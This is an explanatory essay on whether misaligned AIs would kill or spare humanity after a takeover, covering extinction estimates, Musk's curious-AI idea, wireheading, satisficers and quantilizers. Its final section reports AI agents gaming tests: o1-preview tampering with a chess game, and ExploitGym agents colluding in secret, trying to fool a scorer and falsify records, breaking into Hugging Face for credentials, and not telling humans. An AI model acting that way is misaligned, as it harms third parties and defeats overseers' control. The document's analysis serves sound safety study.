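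Chakrabarti (2025) puts many of these reasons in an open letter to future AIs, which he hopes will end up in their training data. One of his arguments, which doesn't depend on aliens or parallel worlds, is that an AI that spreads across the galaxy can't closely control its distant agents, because no signal travels faster than light. Sparing its own makers might help establish a norm that protects it from the agents it makes. This seems to me a weak reason to spare eight billion people, since the agents' behaviour would depend far more on how the AI built them than on its example.

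### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt has used these considerations to estimate rough probabilities, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that the AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. He later revised the comment to give a 40 percent chance that more than half of people would die and a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent would.

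In September 2025 his notes for Redwood Research put extinction at about 25 percent and estimated that half of all living people would die on average. This doesn't quite fit the revised comment, because extinction can't be more likely than the death of over 99 percent of people. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, so a gap of a few points means little. They divide the risk of extinction by cause:

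| Cause of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth unlivable | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead, or wants to do something as bad to them | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% |
| All causes, rounded | 25% |

The figure for industrial growth depends heavily on whether AIs care at all. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own values or from trade. He also sees a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or be racing against other AIs. It might also never act on the motive, much as human organisations rarely do small, easy tasks unrelated to their main work. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent.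 He then adjusts this slightly for possible stronger motives.

One of his critics gives no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care even a little, and most of that comes from the possibility of trade with aliens. Using 15 percent in the same calculation lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from about 70 percent to 12 percent. Nobody has measured either number, so the estimates mainly show where people disagree.

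Another critic expects either fairly few deaths or extinction, because people would resist if an AI's industry began to boil the oceans. For billions to die as a side effect of that industry, the critic argues, the AI would have to care enough to disarm people gently but too little to mind killing them afterwards. This is a good objection if the AI's concern for people affects its choices equally at every stage. But an AI might disarm people gently because that was the safest way to win, and then keep only a few of them in a shelter because that took fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

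### Deaths before anyone has won

A small concern for people may have no effect while the AI is still fighting for control, because sparing them requires little sacrifice only once the AI is secure.

Let the value of controlling everything be 1, and let *c* be the value the AI places on keeping humanity alive. Suppose that killing everyone would raise its chance of winning by Δ. The AI will do it if

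Δ > c.

If *c* is a billionth, the AI would value an attack that raised its chance of winning from 90 to 91 percent ten million times as much as the lives the attack took. Even if *c* were a thousandth, which Greenblatt would count as a large motive, it would value the attack ten times as much. Matolcsi's bargain has the same weakness. He would deduct planets from the AI's reward for every death in the takeover, but an AI that could win the universe won't give up much of its chance of winning to keep a few planets. He admits that his argument wouldn't stop it from launching nuclear weapons at the United States if that helped.

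Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a war between AIs. If they all agreed to wait a few days for the sake of the humans, they would lose almost nothing. In a war, an AI that moves a few days sooner may end up with a much larger share of everything, so each has a strong reason not to wait. He also expects danger from fairly weak AIs, which might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. Redwood Research adds that failed takeovers could kill many people too, and that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from a pandemic.

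Mass killing could also make an AI less likely to win. It would provoke a stronger response, and it might kill the AI's human allies and the people who kept its power stations running. Greenblatt suggests that an AI that gains power gradually may never reach a point where killing lots of people helps, because it would be reckless early on and unnecessary later. He guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a range from almost nobody to a majority.

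A slight concern would therefore protect people best if the AI were so powerful that nothing they did could affect its chances. Δ would then be practically zero, and even a very small *c* could exceed it. Soares expects a single AI to win quickly and decisively, without long wars over resources. If he is right, a little concern would protect people better than it would in the wars between AIs that Christiano describes, provided that the AI had any such concern and directed it at living people.

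## Musk's proposal of a curious AI

An AI that felt no kindness towards people might still want to study them. Elon Musk has hoped for this since July 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. Dezeen, a design magazine, reports that he called this "the best thing that I can come up with" for making AI safe. He expected a very curious AI to favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity". Fortune (2023) reports that in another talk that month he guessed that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are less interesting than humanity.

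The obvious alternative was to program morality into the AI, but Musk asked whose morality it would be. He also feared that an AI with a precise idea of good behaviour could flip to doing the opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the Nintendo character who is Luigi's evil counterpart. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He sees little evidence for the effect, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard not to praise Hitler, and it doesn't. He adds that if the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip, come to prefer boring things and replace our cities with moon dust.

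Musk gave a fuller version of his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want intelligence to spread and last, because a mind has to exist to understand anything. The AI would also be curious about where humanity is going, and it could never find out if it killed everyone. Patel objected that humans want to understand the universe too, but we aren't helping chimpanzees expand. Musk replied that we could exterminate the chimpanzees but have given them protected zones instead.

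Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge, and he told Patel that his claims were only probabilities. When *The Economist* asked him in July 2026 about a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity, he did not dispute the figure, according to 赵 in *马斯克最新访谈*. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample and would probably watch us from a distance, as we watch chimpanzees in a reserve. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) has a translation of that conversation.

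### When a subject stops being interesting

Musk's argument depends on what "interesting" would mean to a machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects AIs to use most of the Sun's light, has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) defines "interesting" precisely enough to build into a program.

His agent keeps a record of everything it observes, and a part of it called the compressor tries to store that record in as few bits as possible. Any pattern helps. An agent that knows Newton's law of gravity doesn't need to store every position of a falling apple, because it can calculate most of them. Each time the compressor finds a better way to store the same record,

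reward = bits needed before − bits needed now.

Something is interesting, in this sense, as long as the agent is getting better at compressing it. A dark room is boring because the agent soon predicts it perfectly. A screen full of static is also boring, because studying it never makes it more predictable.

Suppose an AI's records of human life take up 1,000 units of storage. Of these, 200 record pure accidents that can't be compressed, and the other 800 contain patterns the AI hasn't found yet. Each year of study removes half of the compressible units that remain.

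| Year of studying people | Units the AI could still save | Reward that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 |

Suppose the AI could instead spend a year studying the weather of Jupiter, with the same equipment, and save 60 units. It will study people for three years and then leave for Jupiter, because 60 is more than 50. If a second year on Jupiter would save only 30 units, the AI will return to studying people, if any are still alive. If it can always find a new planet that would save 60 units a year, it will never return.

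The table leaves out the fact that people change, inventing new slang, religions and machines. If they produce 20 units of new patterns every year, the AI's yearly reward falls towards 20 instead of zero, since in the long run it can't learn patterns faster than people produce them. Humanity would then never become completely boring, but the AI would still prefer any subject worth more than 20 units a year.

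Schmidhuber's own forecast fits this quite well. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he expects some AIs to stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it. He thinks most will care more about the new robots and software life that are possible in space. He also expects a great variety of AIs with conflicting goals, adapting to one another. They would probably produce new patterns much faster than we do, so a curious AI would have good reason to study them instead of us. He writes that humans will play no significant part in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, but that this is OK.

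### Fruit flies and rats

Alexander's main objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, yet the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they returned to experiments such as timing how long a rat will swim before it drowns.

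Curiosity naturally leads to experiments like these, because changing one thing and watching what follows is often the quickest way to find out what causes what. Musk's chimpanzees are a poor counterexample. People protect them largely because they care about them, and researchers who wanted to understand hepatitis spent decades infecting chimpanzees with it. Chimpanzee numbers have also fallen despite the reserves, from perhaps a million in 1900 to a few hundred thousand at most today.

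A curious AI might not need many people. A pollster can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points by asking a thousand people chosen at random, and has to ask four thousand to halve the error. Similarly, after studying a few thousand people, an AI might learn very little more about human psychology from the next seven billion. It would lose more by keeping only a few thousand if it was curious about things like stock markets or world religions, which need large populations and, in some cases, people who are free to do as they like.

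Alexander doubts that the AI would need living people. He predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run simulations, many of them as crude as the citizens in the game SimCity. When it had learned enough, it would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation of an interview from December, Musk wants to keep copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. The copies would be useful after a disaster on Earth, but they would also leave a curious AI with slightly less to lose by killing us.

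### Having knowledge and gaining it

Some objections concern an AI that wants to know everything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander similarly imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It behaves well while it is weak, exploring lost Mayan cities and the moons of Neptune. When it is strong enough, it empties the solar system to be sure that it has missed nothing.

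Schmidhuber's agent wouldn't do this, because it is rewarded for learning and an empty solar system would give it as little to learn as the dark room. His definition also deals with another of Alexander's worries, that an AI might replace us with random noise because noise is more complex than we are. Noise can't be compressed, so the agent would get no reward from it.

Yudkowsky found a different weakness and put it to Schmidhuber in public in 2009. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains it. A short program can turn a small secret number, called a seed, into a very long string of digits that looks random. Suppose the agent watches a device print a billion bits this way from a 256-bit seed. It can't compress them, so it stores them all. The device then reveals the seed. The agent now needs to keep only the seed and the short program, so it collects a reward of nearly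 a billion bits. It can build as many of these devices as it likes, and by its own measure it would learn far more from them than from talking to people.

This seems pointless to a human, and Schmidhuber could presumably change the definition to exclude it. But Alexander wouldn't be surprised if most formal definitions of curiosity could be satisfied extremely well by something we would find very boring. Whoever wrote the definition would have to find all such cases before the AI did.

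### What an AI would lose by killing everyone

Patel asked Musk whether an AI might turn our atoms into something more interesting than us. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and would lose "the information associated with humanity". Mowshowitz replied that the AI could make its robots different from each other. But an AI with the resources of a whole solar system can make a huge variety of robots and keep people as well.

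Musk is right that people should be compared with whatever the AI would add by using their share of sunlight too. Earth gets about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If the AI divided all the sunlight into 2.2 billion equal portions and gave each to a different research project, starting with the best, people would only have to be more interesting than the worst project on the list to keep their portion. That might be easy if the AI ran short of good ideas after the first billion. It would be much harder if the AI could fill the list with Yudkowsky's devices, since it would learn as much from the last device as from the first.

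People also have the advantage that an AI can't easily bring them back. Museums have bones of the dodo and a little of its skin, but nobody can now find out what a dodo sounded like, because nobody who could have recorded it thought to ask. An AI may likewise not know which questions about humans it will want to answer in a thousand years. It can always stop keeping people later, whereas killing them is final. Let *q* be the chance that living people will one day teach it something its records can't, *V* the value of learning it, and *k* the value of what it could learn by using their resources for something else. It should keep them while

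q × V > k.

This is the best argument for Musk's proposal, and it gives an AI a real reason to spare people while it knows little about them. But *q* falls as the AI learns more, and it falls a long way if the AI can scan people well enough to rebuild them, because killing them would then be reversible and the AI would need to keep only the scans. The argument also supports keeping a few thousand people in tanks as strongly as it supports sparing a free civilisation, and more strongly if the tanks take up less room.

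A scan still couldn't show what the real humanity would have done next. As with the pinball, tiny accidents add up, so a simulation can show the AI many possible futures but not which one will happen. If the AI wants to know how our actual history turns out, it has to let that history happen. Musk seems to have this in mind when he talks about seeing where humanity goes. Schmidhuber's agent wouldn't be interested, though, because it treats accidents that no law can predict as noise. Musk needs an AI that wants to know what happens next, like someone halfway through a novel. Even that AI might be bad for people, since it could find wars and disasters interesting. Mowshowitz asks whether people would enjoy their lives if an AI arranged them to be as interesting as possible.

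### Making an AI curious

Alexander also argues that nobody could reliably build a curious AI. Developers can reward actions that look curious, but many different goals would produce the same actions during training. An AI might turn out to be curious only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children, because children would complicate matters. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.

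xAI's chatbot, Grok, has already shown how badly an instruction can misfire. In 2025 the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. As If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* recounts, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations. This was a failure of a chatbot's instructions, so it doesn't prove much about the deeper goals of a superintelligence, but Musk himself complained that the trouble lay in the underlying model.

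A real love of truth also would not necessarily bring good values. Patel reminded Musk that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries. Musk answered that people who can't escape a system will do their physics inside it, and that trying to give Grok the right mission is better than not trying. He also wants tools to trace a model's mistakes and deceptions to their origin, much as programmers trace a bug.

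In the December interview, he suggested another goal for AI, maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This would protect people much better than curiosity, because an AI with that goal couldn't keep them in tanks. But people's freedoms conflict, and somebody would have to tell the AI whose should come first. In 2023 Musk hoped that a curious AI would spare him that kind of decision.

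## Agents that stop early or reward themselves

Some people expect that a superintelligence would find an easy way to satisfy itself, or do a decent job and stop, and so never compete with humanity. For example, a curious AI that kept building Yudkowsky's digit-printing devices would be dangerous, but one that built a single device and watched it might never harm anyone.

The best-known shortcut is wireheading, in which an agent sets its own reward signal to the highest value without doing its task. An AI that could keep giving itself the highest reward forever would seem to have no reason to fight anyone for control of the Sun.

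### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied wireheading by giving an imaginary, ideally rational agent a "delusion box". Everything the agent observes passes through the box first, and the agent can program the box to alter it. They considered four agents that want different things:

- An agent that wants reward receives a number between 0 and 1 at every step. It programs the box to show it a 1 every time.
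- An agent that wants to reach a goal judges its success by what it observes, so it has the box show it success.
- An agent that wants to predict its observations has the box show it something predictable.
- An agent that wants knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it can't learn about the world from pictures it has made up itself.

The reward-seeker doesn't need to be sure that its box works. Let P be the chance it gives to having a working box, and *m* the average reward it could earn by honest work. If it relies on the box, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P × m + (1 − P), even supposing that honest work would earn a perfect score in a world without a box. It therefore switches to the box, at the latest, once

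P > 1 / (2 − m).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will have switched by the time it is two-thirds sure.

Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, but the reward-seeker can plan as well as before, because it falsifies only its reward and still sees everything else. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the real world.

Ring and Orseau first consider agents that nothing can harm, then put each agent's program inside the world, where something might alter it. In a simplified case, the reward-seeker's program can either stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that no longer gives itself any reward. The agent gets its perfect score exactly as long as its program stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "arguments" rather than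 proofs, and this one assumes an agent that already knows how its world works. But it removes much of the reassurance that an AI that rewards itself would be harmless, because such an agent would still have a reason to protect itself.

### A fortress around a camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extended this idea in 2022. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains their argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. An agent reads the number through a camera and tries to make it as high as possible. The number on the box and the number in the camera have always matched, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward follows the number in the camera, so from then on the agent tries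 only to raise that number.

An agent that wants its camera to see a 1 forever has to guard against interruptions from asteroids, cosmic rays or humans, even if the 1 is on a piece of paper that needs no energy. Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always make an interruption slightly less likely, so the agent will want all the energy on Earth to protect its camera.

Suppose the agent gives itself a reward of 1 at the start of each year until something interrupts it, and the risk of interruption is *r* per year. If it values all years equally, it expects a total reward of 1/r. An impatient agent that values each year's reward 10 percent less than the previous year's expects 1/(1 − 0.9 × (1 − r)).

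| Yearly risk of interruption | Expected total, patient agent | Expected total, impatient agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9.17 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9.991 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 9.9999 |

Suppose people are responsible for nearly all of a 1 percent risk, and defeating them would cut the risk to 0.01 percent. If it won, the patient agent would multiply its expected total by a hundred, so it should attack if its chance of winning is better than 1 percent. The impatient agent would gain only about 9 percent, so it should attack only if its chance is better than about 92 percent. Impatience therefore protects people from an AI that might well lose, but not much from a superintelligence that is sure to win, because even a tiny gain is then a reason to attack.

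Cohen and Hutter's claim that more guards and machinery always make the agent safer is doubtful. Past some point, adding more might create more risk than it removes, and the agent would stop building. But the agent would probably act against people long before it reached that point, because people, unlike asteroids, can plan and build weapons.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* mentions a different reason for hope, which is that an agent like today's reward-seeking programs may never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. This may be true of simple programs, but an AI that knows which machine it runs on would not have this weakness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that such an AI might start planning long before it tampered with its reward. If it expected far more reward after a takeover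 than before, it might do its ordinary work only to avoid suspicion.

All this assumes that the AI wants reward for its own sake. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that training produces such an AI. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution, trained AIs may want things that merely accompanied reward during training, especially since developers discard systems that openly cheat. Such an AI would have no interest in a delusion box, and whether it stopped early would depend on what it wanted.

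### Good enough

Some people would rather have an AI that does its task and then stops. *Mild optimization*, an online article on AI alignment, uses the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. Even with this small goal, the AI may keep going after it paints the car, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its finished work. It will prefer a 99.99 percent chance of having a pink car to a 99.9 percent chance, so it might turn all the matter within reach into pink cars in case something was wrong with the first.

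A satisficer also has a modest standard. It might accept any plan with at least a 99 percent chance of producing a pink car, without looking for a better one. This helps only if the standard is easy to meet. If there is a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch the AI off before the car is finished, a plan that leaves the switch alone has at most a 95 percent chance of success, so the AI has to make a shutdown less likely.

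Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, found that even a satisficer, an AI that only has to meet a set standard, could have reason to become a maximiser. A maximiser with the same goal would do at least as well, so turning itself into one is another way for the satisficer to meet its standard. It is perhaps the easiest way if the task is complicated and the AI can rewrite its own code.

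One of Armstrong's readers described a case where a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, who likes paperclips and wants an expected total of at least 9, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, since 9 is good enough, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will turn down the 9 to get 10, which raises her expected total to 9. Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing her whole strategy in advance, but she would then be playing exactly as a maximiser would.

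A satisficer that already expects to meet its standard has no reason to change, as other readers objected, but it has no reason not to change either. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky writes that a satisficer will approve of building another satisficer and "may also approve" of building a maximiser. He calls a way of thinking reflectively stable if an agent that has it will build only successors that share it, so satisficing is not reflectively stable.

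A satisficer may build a maximiser, but whether it will depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. An AI that considers familiar plans first and takes the first acceptable one might never reach a plan that involves building a maximiser. If it instead picks an acceptable plan at random for each task, and one in a thousand involves a maximiser, the chance of building one is 0.1 percent for a single task but 63 percent over a thousand tasks. One maximiser may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If only one plan in a million involves a maximiser, the risk over a thousand tasks falls to 0.1 percent. The objection is therefore serious for a satisficer that does many tasks, unless its designers can make such plans very rare.

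### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to do this in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, which she calls a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, weighted for example by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the original weights. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best 10 percent of what people might do.

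Suppose the goal is to make money on the stock market, and one ordinary plan in a million would make a fortune by crashing it. A maximiser will pick that plan if it makes the most money. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps a tenth of all plans, so the market-crashing plan can make up at most one in 100,000 of those that remain. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and therefore

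expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the ordinary expected harm.

This holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful. It also answers Armstrong's objection, as long as building a maximiser is rare among the ordinary actions. How rare it is depends on whose actions the AI learned from. Few people who want a car painted would build a superintelligent maximiser to do it, but an AI that learned from the staff of an AI company might treat this as an ordinary action.

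The guarantee weakens if the AI quantilizes each step of a long plan separately. For example, a disaster might take six steps, each of which a person would take one time in ten, so that people would cause it once in a million attempts. If each of these steps ranks in the top tenth of the actions available, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will take all six. If it quantilizes over whole plans instead, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

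The idea did fairly well when Carey tested it in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), using three simple games in which the score didn't quite measure what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot scored points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel, and a program trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Carey's quantilizers copied only the human demonstrations with the highest scores. They beat the maximising programs on the real aim in all three games, but in two of them a program that copied all the demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers. In the robot game, copying the top 1 percent of demonstrations worked much better than copying all of them.

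Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worth using, because they hold the AI back in everything it does, at "a significant performance cost". Taylor's limit supports this view, since it applies to successes as well as disasters. If one human plan in a billion would cure ageing, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one in 100 million chance of choosing such a plan. To give it a good chance, the designers would have to make q about one in a billion. But the market-crashing plans, at one in a million, could then fill the whole of the top fraction, and the limit would allow the AI to choose one every time.

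A quantilizer is therefore safest when it behaves much like a talented person. It could still be useful if it worked faster than people or did thousands of jobs at once, but it would be hard to make a quantilizer superintelligent without losing most of that safety.

### Afraid of the next model

An AI might also stop short of superintelligence because it was afraid to build one. Salib, the law professor who wants to let AIs make contracts, argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a cleverer successor as people do. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and wants to improve on itself:

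- If it tells its successor to collect steel, the successor may dismantle its maker for the steel.
- If both want to make as many paperclips as they personally can, they are rivals for the same wire, and the successor is the stronger one.
- If it trains the successor by the same scoring system that produced it, the successor may still learn to want something else. Perhaps the first AI came to love bending metal into paperclips, while the second finds that casting them scores higher and comes to love casting. This means more paperclips, but to an AI that cares about bending it is a disaster.

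An AI could copy itself exactly without retraining, but Salib thinks the copies could also become rivals, since an AI trained on its own results will probably want to achieve things itself. He considers faster hardware a limited and fairly safe improvement. But an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice, and a mind that ran much faster might develop new priorities.

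Whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib expects it to see the danger first, because this is easiest, and to learn how to give a successor the right goals last. Salib therefore predicts that progress will stall for a while near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

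They may not have their way, because people can train the next model whether or not the present one approves. An AI that knows this has less reason to hold back. Let *s* be the value it expects if it builds nothing, *w* the value of having a successor that shares its goals, and *a* the chance of getting one. If a hostile successor is worth 0, it should build one when

a × w > s.

Suppose *w* is 1. An AI that could safely carry on as it is, with *s* at 0.9, should try only if its chance of success is better than 90 percent. One that expects its makers to replace it next year might have an *s* of 0.05, and should try if its chance is better than 5 percent.

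*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) expects that AIs able to improve themselves will do so. They might learn to understand and edit their own workings, or design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. Salib would agree that such an AI could improve itself safely, so much of the disagreement is about how long self-improvement would be delayed. Even a delay might not keep an AI harmless, since many copies of a human-level AI on very fast hardware could do a great deal without any new training.

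Salib's argument makes Armstrong's less worrying for a time. A satisficer that insists on a 99 percent chance of success can't choose to build a maximiser if it sees a 5 percent chance that the maximiser will have the wrong goal. It could choose to build one only if it could align the maximiser first or was too ignorant to see the danger.

### Would anybody sell a lazy AI?

Yudkowsky's objection to the AI in the woods, that companies will replace it, applies to all these self-limiting AIs. In the MIRI article about sunlight, he points out that companies advertise AIs that will cure cancer and ageing. An easygoing AI that can't solve such hard problems is not the most profitable AI possible, so OpenAI will keep trying to build a better one. If OpenAI stops, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups will continue.

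He also thinks that persistence comes with ability. Stockfish fights for every pawn because that is part of how it searches for a win. A version that gave away a pawn or two once it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build. Similarly, training an AI on hard problems rewards it for noticing mistakes, going back and trying another route. Some current models are already very persistent in tests. He warns against taking comfort from a friend who has no ambition to rule the universe, because the friend has never been offered the chance.

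The market has room for plenty of AIs that stop early, because for many products extra computing soon costs money without improving the result. A company that sells translations, for example, gains nothing from software that keeps polishing a letter after the customer has sent it. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one very capable AI that doesn't stop, and companies have the most reason to build it for work where a slightly better result is worth a lot, such as drug research, finance or war.

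Customers pay for effort on their own problem. Someone who wants a cancer drug would like an AI that tries hundreds of approaches, but not one that takes over hospitals to run its trials. So the economic argument supports hard-working AIs much better than AIs that want unlimited energy. But a company might not be able to tell the two apart before selling them, particularly if the AI had learned to hide what it wanted.

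Competition could also weaken a limit gradually. Suppose every company sells quantilizers with q = 0.1, and one cuts q to 0.01 to get better results. Its competitors have to follow, and soon somebody tries 0.001. Each tenfold cut allows ten times as much harm. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, then after five such cuts from 0.1 the guarantee no longer rules out a catastrophe on every task, even though no company decided to build a maximiser.

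Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty to shut down all development of superintelligence. If the pressure mainly affects the most ambitious systems, a narrower rule might be enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest in The Conversation that governments could ban AIs that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include humans. Companies could still offer translation software, but they would have to give up the systems they stood to gain most from, and a single company that broke the rule could undo the others' restraint.

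## The Hugging Face break-in and other tests of how far agents go

Companies already run AI agents that work on a problem for days. Some of these agents have faced problems that no permitted method could solve but a forbidden one might. Their behaviour is the most direct evidence available on whether a trained AI holds back when it could reach its goal by breaking the rules.

In an early case from 2024, OpenAI was testing its model o1-preview on a security exercise known as capture the flag, in which the player has to break into a program on another machine and bring back a piece of secret text, the flag, as proof. A fault kept the target program from starting. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in MIRI's article about sunlight, the model looked around the network, found an opening that somebody had left in the testing system by mistake, and briefly tried to repair the target. When that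 failed, it started a new copy of the target in a way that handed over the flag.

OpenAI reported that its systems remained secure. An employee who got around a broken tool in this way might be praised. Yudkowsky saw the episode as an example of the persistence he thinks comes with ability.

In February 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues published chess experiments in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. They told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. o1-preview, which had no real hope of winning by normal play, tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts (37 percent) and won seven games that way. DeepSeek's R1 tried it in more than 10 percent of its games. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

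In one game o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The instruction allows that reading, but almost anyone who gave it would want checkmate by legal moves. The program that keeps the score registers a win if the stored position is a winning one, so changing that position also works. Stockfish can only make moves, but an AI that can also edit the stored position may win in a way nobody intended. In nearly two-thirds of its attempts, however, o1-preview didn't tamper with the game.

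### Breaking in to learn about the scoring

A much larger case came in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what they found.

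OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises much like capture the flag. Each agent had to get its flag by using one particular flaw in a target program. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents could not do their task honestly.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. One agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed a place where others could read what it wrote and asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than fifty agents were exchanging messages there, and eventually about 1,200 were. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

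The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second program would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got a flag the wrong way. They spent several days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up. They built easier versions of their targets, looked for ways to falsify their own records, and tried to find out how the scoring worked.

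The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there, such as records of earlier attempts at the exercises. On 11 July one of them found a way to read private files. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, including more than 90 percent of those that had already been using the message board for some hours. Early the next day many agents stopped at once, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

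METR used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get login details or shared computing resources | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
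| To do a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check this sorting closely, but it fits the rest of their report. None of the motives listed was to harm Hugging Face. The company had something the agents might find useful, much as people in Yudkowsky's remark have atoms an AI might use. The 66 agents that sought login details or computing resources are a modest example of instrumental convergence.

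The break-in also gives some reason to doubt that an AI interested only in its own score would sit quietly and reward itself. These agents behaved as if they wanted a better score, and they broke into another company's computers while trying to get one.

### What the agents knew

The agents often wrote that the attack fell outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One noted that breaking into outside systems was not part of the exercise, but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines.

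The agents were sometimes scrupulous in odd ways. One asked the others on the message board for permission to email a researcher and request access to some data. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Yet none of the agents told a human what was going on, and METR found at most six that considered it.

So many agents may have joined the break-in because an agent with an impossible task expects to gain almost nothing by carrying on as it is. As with the AI that is hard to please, even a slim chance of success is then enough reason to try, unless the harm matters to it about as much as the prize. Many of these agents broke into Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help them.

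Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, some of the ExploitGym agents agreed to end their own runs early, or to risk ruining their own task, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It still had a large budget, but it believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing a flag it wasn't supposed to have.

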